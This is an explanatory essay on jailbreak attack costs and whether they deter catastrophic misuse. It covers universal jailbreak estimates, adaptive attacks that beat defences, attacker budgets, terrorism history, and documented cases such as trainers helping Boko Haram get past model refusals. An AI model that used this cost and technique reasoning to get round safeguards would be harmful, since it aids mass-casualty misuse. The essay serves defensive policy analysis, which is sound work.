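# How Much Attack Cost Is Enough to Deter Catastrophic Misuse of AI Models

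## What attack cost is and how it can stop an attacker

Companies that develop advanced AI models build safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Someone with enough money, time, computing power or skill can usually get past them. Developers and governments therefore need to know how much of these resources an attack must require to keep realistic attackers from using a model to cause mass harm.

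In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran a common set of attacks against four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attacker would spend about $58 on average to find a reusable way past the safeguards of Grok 4.5. They found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. Almost anyone can raise $58. A determined individual could also raise $14,200, perhaps by selling a car, and an organised group could pay it easily. Whether either cost is enough to deter an attacker depends on who they are and what they stand to gain.

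### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous material in requests or answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Fable 5, uses classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Developers also monitor how customers use a model, and they can close accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, covers both classifiers and user monitoring in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) and describes such measures as still "nascent". Layers can raise the cost of an attack because an attacker has to get past all of them, and a gap in one may not help if another still stops the attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best-defended models in their test to more than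 a year of work on layered defences.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Researchers find new ones regularly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, which makes the ones that attackers keep secret especially worrying.

A jailbreak that produces a single forbidden answer is of limited use to someone planning mass harm, who will have many questions over weeks or months. The greater concern is a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading models, Davies compares it to a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information. Studies use different thresholds for "universal".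 Timm and colleagues, for example, require a jailbreak to succeed on at least 75% of their 72 test requests in one domain.

Reusing a jailbreak can make an attack cheaper. Suppose a project needs answers to 200 dangerous questions. If each answer requires its own jailbreak at $50, the attacker pays $10,000. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak for $2,000, they pay that once and then little more than the ordinary fee for each question. Other people can also use the same jailbreak if its finder shares or sells it.

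How serious a jailbreak is depends on more than its cost. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how broad a range of content they unlock and how easy they are to use. An expensive jailbreak that unlocks all of biology may be a much more serious problem than a cheap one that gives only information found in any library.

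### What an attacker has to spend

Attack cost means everything an attacker must spend to get past safeguards: money, time, computing power, expertise and exposure to being caught.

Money is the easiest part of attack cost to count, and published prices often cover little else. The $58 figure covers only the fees for using Grok 4.5 and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for generating and testing jailbreaks. Someone without that software would have to spend time building an equivalent or doing the work by hand.

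Computing power matters most when the attacker runs other AI models to search for a jailbreak. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they require. This number does not depend on the attacker's chips, and anyone who knows the hardware and its price can convert the number into hours, energy or dollars.

Expertise can cut the other costs sharply. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random, and 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5. They then asked an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to help their owners find and fix weaknesses, to assemble 500 candidates from the same building blocks, and 385 worked. An attacker with that person's judgment would need far fewer attempts, and so less money, than a beginner who guesses.

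The risk of exposure is harder to express in dollars. Each failed attempt may leave a trace that leads the developer to close the account or alert the police. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a race in which a refused attacker gives up, attracts the attention of security staff or finds a weaker model. An attacker who fears prison may give this risk more weight than any fee.

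Attackers can often substitute one resource for another. *Schneider on Security*, a computer security textbook, lists funding, talent, time and organisational support among an attacker's resources, and adds that motivation can substitute for funding. But some substitutions add risk. A rich beginner who hires an expert, for instance, has to tell that expert something about the plan, which makes arrest more likely.

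Attack cost also differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the harmful help the attacker wants. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two models that are asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries gives both models a success rate of 100%, although attacking the second model took ten times the work.

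The same difficulty affects results for newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra. But they are not independent, since some requests may fail every time and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth try. Estimating attack cost from the success rate also requires knowing what each attempt costs and what happens to the attacker after a failure.

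### The work factor

Cryptographers have long dealt with systems that an attacker can break in principle. They ask how much effort a break would take, called the work factor, and whether a given attacker could manage it. Whether a password is strong enough, for example, depends on who is attacking it. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. A person who types one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, and may well give up. A computer that tries a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

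Breaking a modern cipher by brute force takes more computation than any attacker can perform. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes 2¹²⁸ operations, which would keep a machine performing a billion billion operations per second running for about ten trillion years. Cryptographers treat the cipher as secure because this attack, though possible, is not feasible.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for judging language models in the same way. Their case is strong, because whether a model can be broken no longer distinguishes it from other models. Davies reports that his team has found jailbreaks for every leading model it has tested, but that finding them has become much harder as developers have improved their defences. A pass-or-fail test would fail all of these models and would not show the improvement.

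The analogy has a serious weakness, however, because researchers have no comparable theory for calculating an AI model's attack cost and can only estimate it from the attacks that people have tried. Cryptographers work from a precise description of a cipher, and they calculate its work factor from the best attack they know, after mathematicians have spent years looking publicly for a better one. Even this figure can fall. The designers of Triple DES intended the cipher to require 2¹⁶⁸ operations, but a known attack needs about 2¹¹².

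As a result, a working jailbreak sets an upper limit on the true attack cost, since an attacker can always copy the method and may find a cheaper one, but a failed search for one sets a lower limit only for attackers who search in the same way. The $14,200 figure is a lower limit of this kind. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a model's responses and can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Failed searches have been misleading before. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers tailored attacks to 12 defences, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero, and got past them more than 90% of the time.

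Developers also lack a reliable way to raise attack cost. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of trying every key, but further training of a model can raise or lower attack cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, a small public model, with three methods of attack. After an early stage of training, the most efficient method needed about 52 trillion operations per request to succeed half the time. After the final stage, it needed about 26 trillion.

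### How cost stops an attacker

A high attack cost can stop someone because they cannot afford the attack, because the result is not worth it to them, or because another route is cheaper. The effect on public safety differs in each case. Someone who cannot afford the attack may still want to carry it out, and will return to it if the price falls or a donor appears. Someone who decides the attack is not worth the trouble may drop the plan altogether. Someone who finds a cheaper route goes ahead with the plan without using this model.

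Ehghaghi and colleagues assume that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks by their return on investment. The basic test follows from this. An attacker proceeds only if the attack cost is within their budget and below their expected gain:

**C ≤ B and C < Δp × V**

Here C is the attack cost and B is the most the attacker can spend. Δp is the uplift, which is how much the model's help increases the attacker's chance of causing harm. V is the value the attacker places on success, in the same units as C.

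A hypothetical attacker has $5,000 and values success at $100,000. A model's help would raise their chance of success from 1% to 4%, so the expected gain from using it is 3% of $100,000, or $3,000. If the attack cost is $58, the attacker proceeds. At $4,000, they could pay, but the cost would exceed the expected gain. At $14,200, they could not afford the attack.

Now suppose that a second model offers the same help for $58. The attacker will not pay more than that to break into the first model, so strengthening its safeguards beyond this point does not make the harm less likely. An attacker's willingness to pay, the most they would spend before they quit or switch, is therefore the lowest of their budget, their expected gain and the price of the next best route. Cheap alternatives exist. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of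 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in 98% to 100% of tests across every domain it tried.

The formula simplifies how attackers make decisions. An attacker's budget includes skill and nerve as well as money, and either may run out while there is still plenty of money. Some attackers want revenge or a place in history, which makes V difficult to state in dollars. Attackers also act on what they believe the cost to be. They may start and get caught if they wrongly think a model is easy to jailbreak, or never try if they wrongly think it is impossible.

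### Why catastrophic harm makes the question hard

For most crimes, a measure that deters nearly everyone is a success. In a textbook chapter on computer security, Hailperin describes the usual approach, in which managers weigh the likelihood and consequences of failure and spend money on protection in proportion to the risk it removes. He also points out that money may not adequately measure some consequences, such as the failure of a system essential to national security. An attack that kills thousands of people belongs in this group. Nobody can reverse it, and no amount of prevented fraud makes up for it.

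Suppose that 1,000 people would try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack if the attack cost were zero, and that the actual attack cost deters 99% of them. If each of the remaining ten has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10%. A government might find that risk intolerable, even though a bank would be very pleased to deter 99% of fraudsters.

The ten who remain are also unlikely to be typical of the original thousand. A price deters the poorest and least committed attackers first, so those left tend to have more money, skill or determination, and their chance of success may be well above average.

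An attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks in random order may find one that works for much less than the average cost. If the average is $14,200, someone with only $1,420 still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding one.

Researchers disagree about how strong developers' defences should be. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. Timm and colleagues write that any universal jailbreak in a severe domain suggests a need for better defences. The first standard is surely sensible for spam or petty fraud. For weapons that could kill thousands, it works only if "realistic" includes the rare attacker with savings, patience and skill. Such a person is hard to rule out, which is the main argument for aiming for near-zero attack success instead.

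## What realistic attackers can spend

Realistic attackers range from lone beginners with a few thousand dollars to state agencies with a thousand specialists. Two published scales give figures for what they can spend.

### Two published scales

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an example argument that a developer could use to show that its safeguards keep risk below a stated level. The attacker is a "novice actor" or "lone wolf", an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt only when someone spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes people who type one alarming question out of curiosity or anger.

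In the example, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably pay. But most of the calculation is about time, comparing the weeks novices would spend on an attempt with the weeks safeguards would add. That emphasis seems right, since novices often have more spare time than money.

The argument assumes that the model adds to the risk only by helping novices. A developer who used the same argument would need separate evidence that the model gives skilled individuals and organised groups no important help.

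*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, covers a much wider range of attackers. It sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| RAND level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | One person with general security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
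| 2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One person with general security skills and some existing tools | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency or similar institution | 100 experts from varied fields | About a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, with knowledge years ahead of published research | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

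RAND's budgets cover one operation, while the novice's $30,000 limit covers all the money that person has. A novice near that limit could therefore outspend RAND's level 2 professional while having less skill than its level 1 amateur.

### Applying RAND's scale to jailbreaks

RAND designed its scale for the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. The report lists 38 methods a thief might use, including bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins, but leaves out misuse of the service that ordinary customers use. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model starts as one of those customers, with an account and a way to pay, and doesn't have to break into a building or network. Much of what a level 5 operation has and a level 3 one lacks, such as spies and access to telephone networks, would probably help little with a jailbreak.

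The relevant skills differ too. A thief needs people who understand computer security. Someone planning a chemical attack has to get past the safeguards, then judge whether the answers are right and carry them out in a laboratory. A good hacker may lack the chemistry skills to do that. On RAND's scale, money, people and skill rise together, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. Level 3 alone includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists.

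A jailbreaker's money also has to cover more than the attack, whereas RAND's budgets cover only the theft. A novice with $30,000 has to buy equipment and materials, and perhaps rent somewhere to work. If those cost $20,000, only $10,000 remains for getting help from a model, so the novice can't afford a $14,200 attack even though it costs less than half of the original budget.

RAND's experts also rated the chance that a single operation would succeed, so their scores do not reflect how many attackers there are. Only a few states have level 5 agencies, but millions of people have a few thousand dollars and some free time. Even if almost none of those people want to kill anyone, a developer may face more novice attackers than state ones.

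In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale to the theft of technical know-how. They kept the five levels of attacker but drew up a new list of 44 methods of attack. The scale would need similar work for jailbreaks before anyone could say which safeguards stop which level of attacker. For now, RAND's levels are most useful as a rough guide to how large an operation can be.

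### Six types of attacker

In the table below, the lone novice entry is based on Clymer and colleagues, and the criminal group and state programme entries are based on RAND's top three levels. The other entries are rough estimates from the historical cases after the table.

| Attacker | People | Money | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 1 | Under $30,000 for the whole plot | Weeks to months | Little or none in the relevant field |
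| Skilled individual | 1 | Similar, plus perhaps an employer's laboratory | Months | Professional training in one field |
| Small cell | 2 to 10 | Often under $10,000 | Months | Usually no scientific training |
| Criminal group | About 10 | Up to $1 million | Several months | Strong in hacking, weak in biology and chemistry |
| Wealthy sect or insurgent organisation | Thousands of members, with dozens on the project | Millions of dollars | Years | Uneven, with a few graduates or outside trainers |
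| State programme | 100 to 1,000 or more | $10 million to $1 billion or more | A year to decades | Expert in most fields |

Every attacker in the table could afford to jailbreak the weaker models that FAR.AI tested. The Cognitive Revolution puts the cost of each universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300 in fees. The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, however, take a determined expert weeks to break.

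A criminal group may have such an expert, and a state certainly does. A novice would have to become one or hire one. Three weeks of full-time work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000. Some novices could pay that, but they would also have to find an expert willing to do the work. For the best-defended models, the need for expertise may therefore exclude more people than the price does.

### What limited past attackers

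Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leaders came to believe that they should hasten the apocalypse, had far more money than most terrorists. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises what Richard Danzig and colleagues learned by interviewing senior members, some of them on death row, for a study published by the think tank Center for a New American Security. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

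Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed anyway. Members sprayed what they had made around Tokyo in 1990 and again in 1993, apparently without making anyone ill. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the sect produced 450 tonnes of a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning.

The sect had much more success with chemical weapons. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Both programmes had the same leaders and funds, so money cannot explain the difference. Bleek points to tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a job, which he thinks matters more when the work involves living organisms. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little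 feel for working with bacteria.

Lack of skill was the main limit on Aum's biological work, and impatience made the problem worse. Bleek describes short attention spans and little regard for technical difficulty, and blames the failure as much on bungling as on the inherent problems of biological weapons. A more careful group with the same money might have got further. Fear of the police also ruled out some options. Members chose not to order samples from legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase.

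Aum's case suggests that price alone may not deter some attackers. The sect could have spent a million dollars, enough for 70 jailbreak searches at $14,200 each. It also lacked expert advice, which a capable AI model might offer. How much that advice would have helped is uncertain, because tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. Still, someone who can describe a failure and ask what went wrong is better placed than someone with only a textbook.

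The 2001 anthrax letters required almost the opposite mix of resources. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. In 2010 the US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory who had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, had acted alone. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. The panel also thought that preparing the spores could have taken anywhere from a few days to several months.

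If the Department of Justice was right, the attacker needed very little money, because his employer had already paid for the laboratory and decades of training had given him the scarce resource, skill. Safeguards on an AI model would have done little to stop such a person, however much they cost to break, because he hardly needed a model's advice.

Most terrorists attempt simpler attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Such attacks are cheap. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Her report, *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe* (2015), estimates that three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Nearly half of the cells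 paid for everything themselves.

These figures show what the cells spent, which may be less than they could have raised. A cell that needed another $14,200 might have borrowed or stolen it. But that sum would have more than doubled the cost of a typical plot, and the cell already had cheaper methods it trusted. Money probably didn't limit the attacks these cells chose. For a weapon that could kill thousands, lack of skill would have been the limit. CSIS notes that members of terrorist groups are not usually elite scientists or engineers.

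The Soviet biological weapons programme had resources that no terrorist group has approached. The government secretly expanded it after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, its nominally civilian arm, describes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) a network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme's scientists still needed years to develop and test individual weapons, so time and the difficulty of the science, rather than money, limited their progress.

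Lack of money was not clearly what limited the attackers in any of these cases. But the sample is tiny, and it is badly skewed because people who gave up for lack of funds rarely leave a record. Cost may therefore have deterred many would-be attackers who are missing from it.

### Who has misused AI so far

The best-documented misuse by a state comes from China. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful before Anthropic closed their accounts.

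Anthropic calls the operation "well-resourced" and professionally coordinated but gives no budget or team size. The group's main investment seems to have been software that let many copies of Claude work together. Most of its hacking tools were open source, and people did only 10% to 20% of the work. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

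If a few people can supervise work that once took a large team, headcount becomes a poorer guide to what an attacker can do. A criminal group of ten might run an operation at level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic similarly expects less experienced groups to be able to carry out large attacks of this kind. But the operators in 2025 still needed enough knowledge to check Claude's work, because it sometimes invented or exaggerated results.

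Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, shows what an organisation with less technical skill can do. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members for a study published in July 2026. The former members told her that both main factions had set up specialist AI units, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. These units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms and answered commanders' questions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

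The factions got much of their skill from outsiders. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025, trained selected commanders and gave them laptops. One session had 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. In Chow (2026), *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, a former commander recalls first seeing OpenAI's logo when dozens of members gathered around a big screen. Trainers also gave advice later, when a model refused a request.

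All this probably cost little money. Twenty laptops at $500 each and twenty subscriptions at $20 a month would come to $14,800 in the first year, which is close to FAR.AI's lower limit for finding one universal jailbreak in the strongest models. The larger investment, most of which a dollar figure leaves out, was in trainers who would travel to a war zone and members whom the factions could spare for the work.

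The former members described refusals as a manageable problem. According to HSToday, the study did not test whether the group could get past the latest safeguards or measure how much AI had improved its attacks. The evidence is the recollections of former members, who may exaggerate or misremember. They agree that the factions used AI for conventional weapons and tactics, though some expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons.

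Even with these limits, the study seriously weakens any safety argument that considers only novices. Most of Boko Haram's fighters would count as novices if they worked alone, but as a group they had trainers, spare accounts and colleagues who could try again after a refusal. A developer that tests its safeguards only against novices working alone would underestimate such a group.

More recent cases involve a wider range of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible ranged from spyware vendors and "politically motivated individuals" to state-sponsored groups, according to the broadcaster WDBO. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that people also tried to use Claude to develop software for conventional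 weapons, including missiles and armed drones. Anthropic described three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the context suggests the involvement of the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement.

The biological cases in the same report are harder to place in the table. Anthropic blocked researchers whose work could have led to biological weapons, but did not name them or their institutions. If they were trained scientists with laboratories, they had far more skill than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' argument. Their aims are also uncertain, since legitimate research on dangerous viruses can look much like weapons work to an outsider.

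At the other end of the scale, ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* discusses a teenager arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, who police allege used AI in possible planning. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, told DW that they had seen extremists online sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who split that bill may have very little to spend, although they could have other reasons to share an account.

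These cases cannot show how common each type of attacker is, because developers report only the misuse they detect, and careful attackers are harder to detect. RAND likewise argues that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, so a count of known operations understates what the best attackers do.

### Why states are different

No plausible jailbreak price would strain a state's budget. RAND cites estimates that North Korea, a poor country, spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. The lower figure would pay for about 28,000 searches at $14,200 each. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

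A state may also pay much less than the listed price. Security specialists often describe an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, such as $500,000 for a way to take control of the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this is misleading for states, because their agencies keep teams and tools that they reuse. An agency with a permanent jailbreaking team would spend little extra on each new model.

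However, states often have the least need for a model's help. A government with a weapons programme already employs scientists and owns laboratories, and it may be able to build its own models or steal someone else's. In the basic test, its budget B is practically unlimited, but the uplift Δp may be close to zero, in which case even a $58 jailbreak would not be worth the effort.

That reasoning applies better to knowledge than to labour. China has plenty of skilled hackers, but a group it sponsored still used Claude, apparently because the model could do a lot of routine work very quickly. A weapons programme might want a model for the same reason.

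States also vary widely in how much they could gain from an AI model. The most advanced have little to learn from a commercial chatbot about weapons they built decades ago. A poorer government or a state-backed armed movement may have ample funds but few specialists, which makes it more like Aum Shinrikyo than the Soviet Union. Such attackers can pay almost any price a developer is likely to impose, and expert help could make a real difference to them.

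## What success is worth to an attacker

An attacker who can afford a jailbreak will buy one only if the model's help is worth the price. A criminal can estimate the value of that help in dollars, but someone who wants to kill for a cause usually can't. How far that person will go depends on limits other than price.

### The value of the model's help

The model's help is worth less than the whole attack, because an attacker might succeed without it or fail even with it. The basic test put the expected gain from that help at Δp × V, which in words gives:

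**Most an attacker would pay = value of success × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)**

In a made-up example, a criminal would make $1 million by breaking into a company's network. They have a 20% chance of succeeding alone and a 30% chance with a model's help. The extra ten percentage points are worth $100,000 on average, so the criminal would pay up to that much for the help. If it cost $120,000, they would do better to work alone, even though a successful break-in would bring in more than eight times that amount.

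For the same prize, an expert whose chance of success would rise from 90% to 92% should pay at most $20,000, and a beginner whose chance would rise from zero to 1% should pay at most $10,000. The person who should pay the most is someone in between, who can do much of the work but not all of it. Among people who want to make a biological weapon, that may be a trained scientist who lacks one laboratory skill, rather than a beginner.

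The limit rises if the model also saves work or if the attacker can reuse the jailbreak. If the model did $30,000 worth of programming that the criminal would otherwise buy, they could pay up to $130,000. If they planned ten similar break-ins and expected the jailbreak to work for all of them, they could pay up to $1.3 million. Developers can therefore make a jailbreak worth less to a buyer by fixing jailbreaks quickly.

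Attackers also have to guess both chances in advance. Someone who overrates a model may spend far more to get its help than that help is worth, so a developer can't assume that a model that offers little help will attract only low-effort attempts.

### What buyers pay for software flaws

Hackers and governments buy and sell undisclosed software flaws and exploits, the tools that take advantage of those flaws. Like a universal jailbreak, an exploit can work repeatedly until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Its price gives a rough idea of what buyers will spend on a reusable way past a defence.

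Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that his contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. Court documents suggest that the broker was Operation Zero, according to SecurityWeek.

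Advertised prices are much higher. In 2023, Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a complete set of exploits against iPhones or Android phones, SecurityWeek reported. But such a set is rare, and no known sale came close to that price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, estimates that brokers have paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum.

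The same compilation shows how much the value of one flaw can vary between buyers. In the 2000s the security researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a flaw in Linux to American government agencies. One offered $10,000, and another offered $80,000 if the flaw worked on a particular version. Miller sold it for $50,000. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into a single iPhone, which had belonged to an attacker in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California.

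Most of the buyers in the compilation are governments or companies that supply them. Their spending is weak evidence of how much criminals would spend, because criminals have to recover their money.

### What ransomware gangs earn

Ransomware gangs encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, reports in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that 23% of the victims in its cases paid in the third quarter of 2025, and that the average payment was $376,941. An extortion attempt therefore brought in about $87,000 on average. A gang that spent $14,200 on a jailbreak could recover the money from one extra break-in and have most of the income left for other costs.

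Gangs spend much less than this when they can. Many buy access to a company's network from other hackers, and the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026). But they will pay more for a valuable target. Coveware reports that a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom for access through his work computer, which would have been about $57,000 on an average payment. The usual price is therefore a poor guide to the most that gangs would pay.

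A price that removes the profit should still stop a criminal gang, which wants money and has no reason to spend $120,000 on help that will bring in $100,000. The price doesn't have to match the harm to society, which can be much larger than the criminal's gain. The Record reports that an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage. That is about three times the $820 million that the research company Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs in 2025.

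Reducing the profit from ransomware has had a weaker effect than removing it would. Chainalysis first traced $813 million in ransom payments for 2024, then raised the figure to $892 million as it identified more of them. Its first figure for 2025 was almost the same as its first figure for 2024, but gangs claimed 50% more attacks, so their income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

According to Coveware, some gangs left the business as their profits shrank, while others chose richer victims and spent more on each attack. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the median payment in the company's cases was $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but a few very large payments pulled the average up to $1.88 million. Many of the largest came from law firms attacked by Silent Ransom, a gang that sent people into offices posing as IT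 staff. A jailbreak price that made typical victims unprofitable might still leave victims like these well worth attacking.

### Why money is a poor measure for ideological attackers

The formula doesn't work for an attacker who would sacrifice anything for a cause, because they value success so highly that even a tiny improvement in the chance of success justifies any cost.

Such an attacker still has a limited budget. A group with $20,000 could spend it on a jailbreak or on rifles, and it can compare the two options without putting a dollar value on either kind of attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group considers one mass-casualty attack as good as ten ordinary ones. It has a 60% chance of carrying out an ordinary attack and a 3% chance of carrying out a mass-casualty one. Ten times 3% is 30%, which is less than 60%, so the group chooses the ordinary attack. If a model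 raised the 3% to 8%, the group would choose the mass-casualty attack instead. Safeguards that kept the chance below 6% would prevent that switch, however much the group cared about its cause.

Impatience and fear of the police can limit a group before lack of money does, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo. The longer a plot takes, the more time members have to quarrel, lose interest or talk to the police.

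### Deterrence by denial

Fear of failure can also deter attackers. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with penalties afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which persuades them that the attack will probably fail. Safeguards can deter by denial if they keep an attacker from getting the model's help or leave them with partial answers too unreliable to act on.

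The RAND researchers Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, applied the idea to al-Qaeda after the September 2001 attacks. They argue that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. A foot soldier may be ready to die, but would much rather die in a spectacular success than in a failed mission. Leaders also worry about failure, because their power depends on whether they seem to be winning. Davis and Jenkins doubt that anyone could persuade a committed member of al-Qaeda to give up terrorism, but they think deterrence could keep that person from attacking a particular target.

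One al-Qaeda plot against New York fits this account. Iyman Faris, a truck driver from Ohio, looked into cutting the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. According to American prosecutors, he decided that the bridge's structure and security made success very unlikely, and in early 2003 he sent his contacts a coded message saying "the weather is too hot".

Attackers who give up one method may turn to another. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied international terrorism between 1968 and 1988 and found that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The same reasoning may help explain why most terrorists use guns and bombs, which are simple and have worked before. For a developer trying to prevent catastrophe, an attacker's switch from a biological weapon to a rifle is a partial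 success, because people may still die but probably far fewer.

### Groups that kept trying

Some groups do not switch to simpler weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried biological weapons again after its first attempts failed.

Al-Qaeda tried for most of a decade to acquire nuclear or biological weapons. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, told a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993 for $1.5 million. He did not know whether the sale went through, and al-Qaeda never produced a nuclear weapon. It later turned to anthrax and recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biology. The 9/11 Commission found that he spent several months trying to grow the bacteria at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, rather than cost or discouragement, ended the work there.

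Al-Qaeda was also using simpler methods throughout this period. It had enough people and money to pursue several methods at once, so failure with one weapon didn't force it to choose between them. A small cell with enough people and money for only one plot is more likely to drop an unreliable method.

Denial may also have less effect on people who see the attempt itself as a kind of success. *Global Counterterrorism*, a paper on terrorism and deterrence, cites the writer Lee Harris, who saw the September 2001 attacks as a symbolic drama more than a strategy for victory. Some attackers probably do have symbolic aims. But even a symbolic attack needs an audience, and nobody sees a plot that ends with a failed bacterial culture in a rented room.

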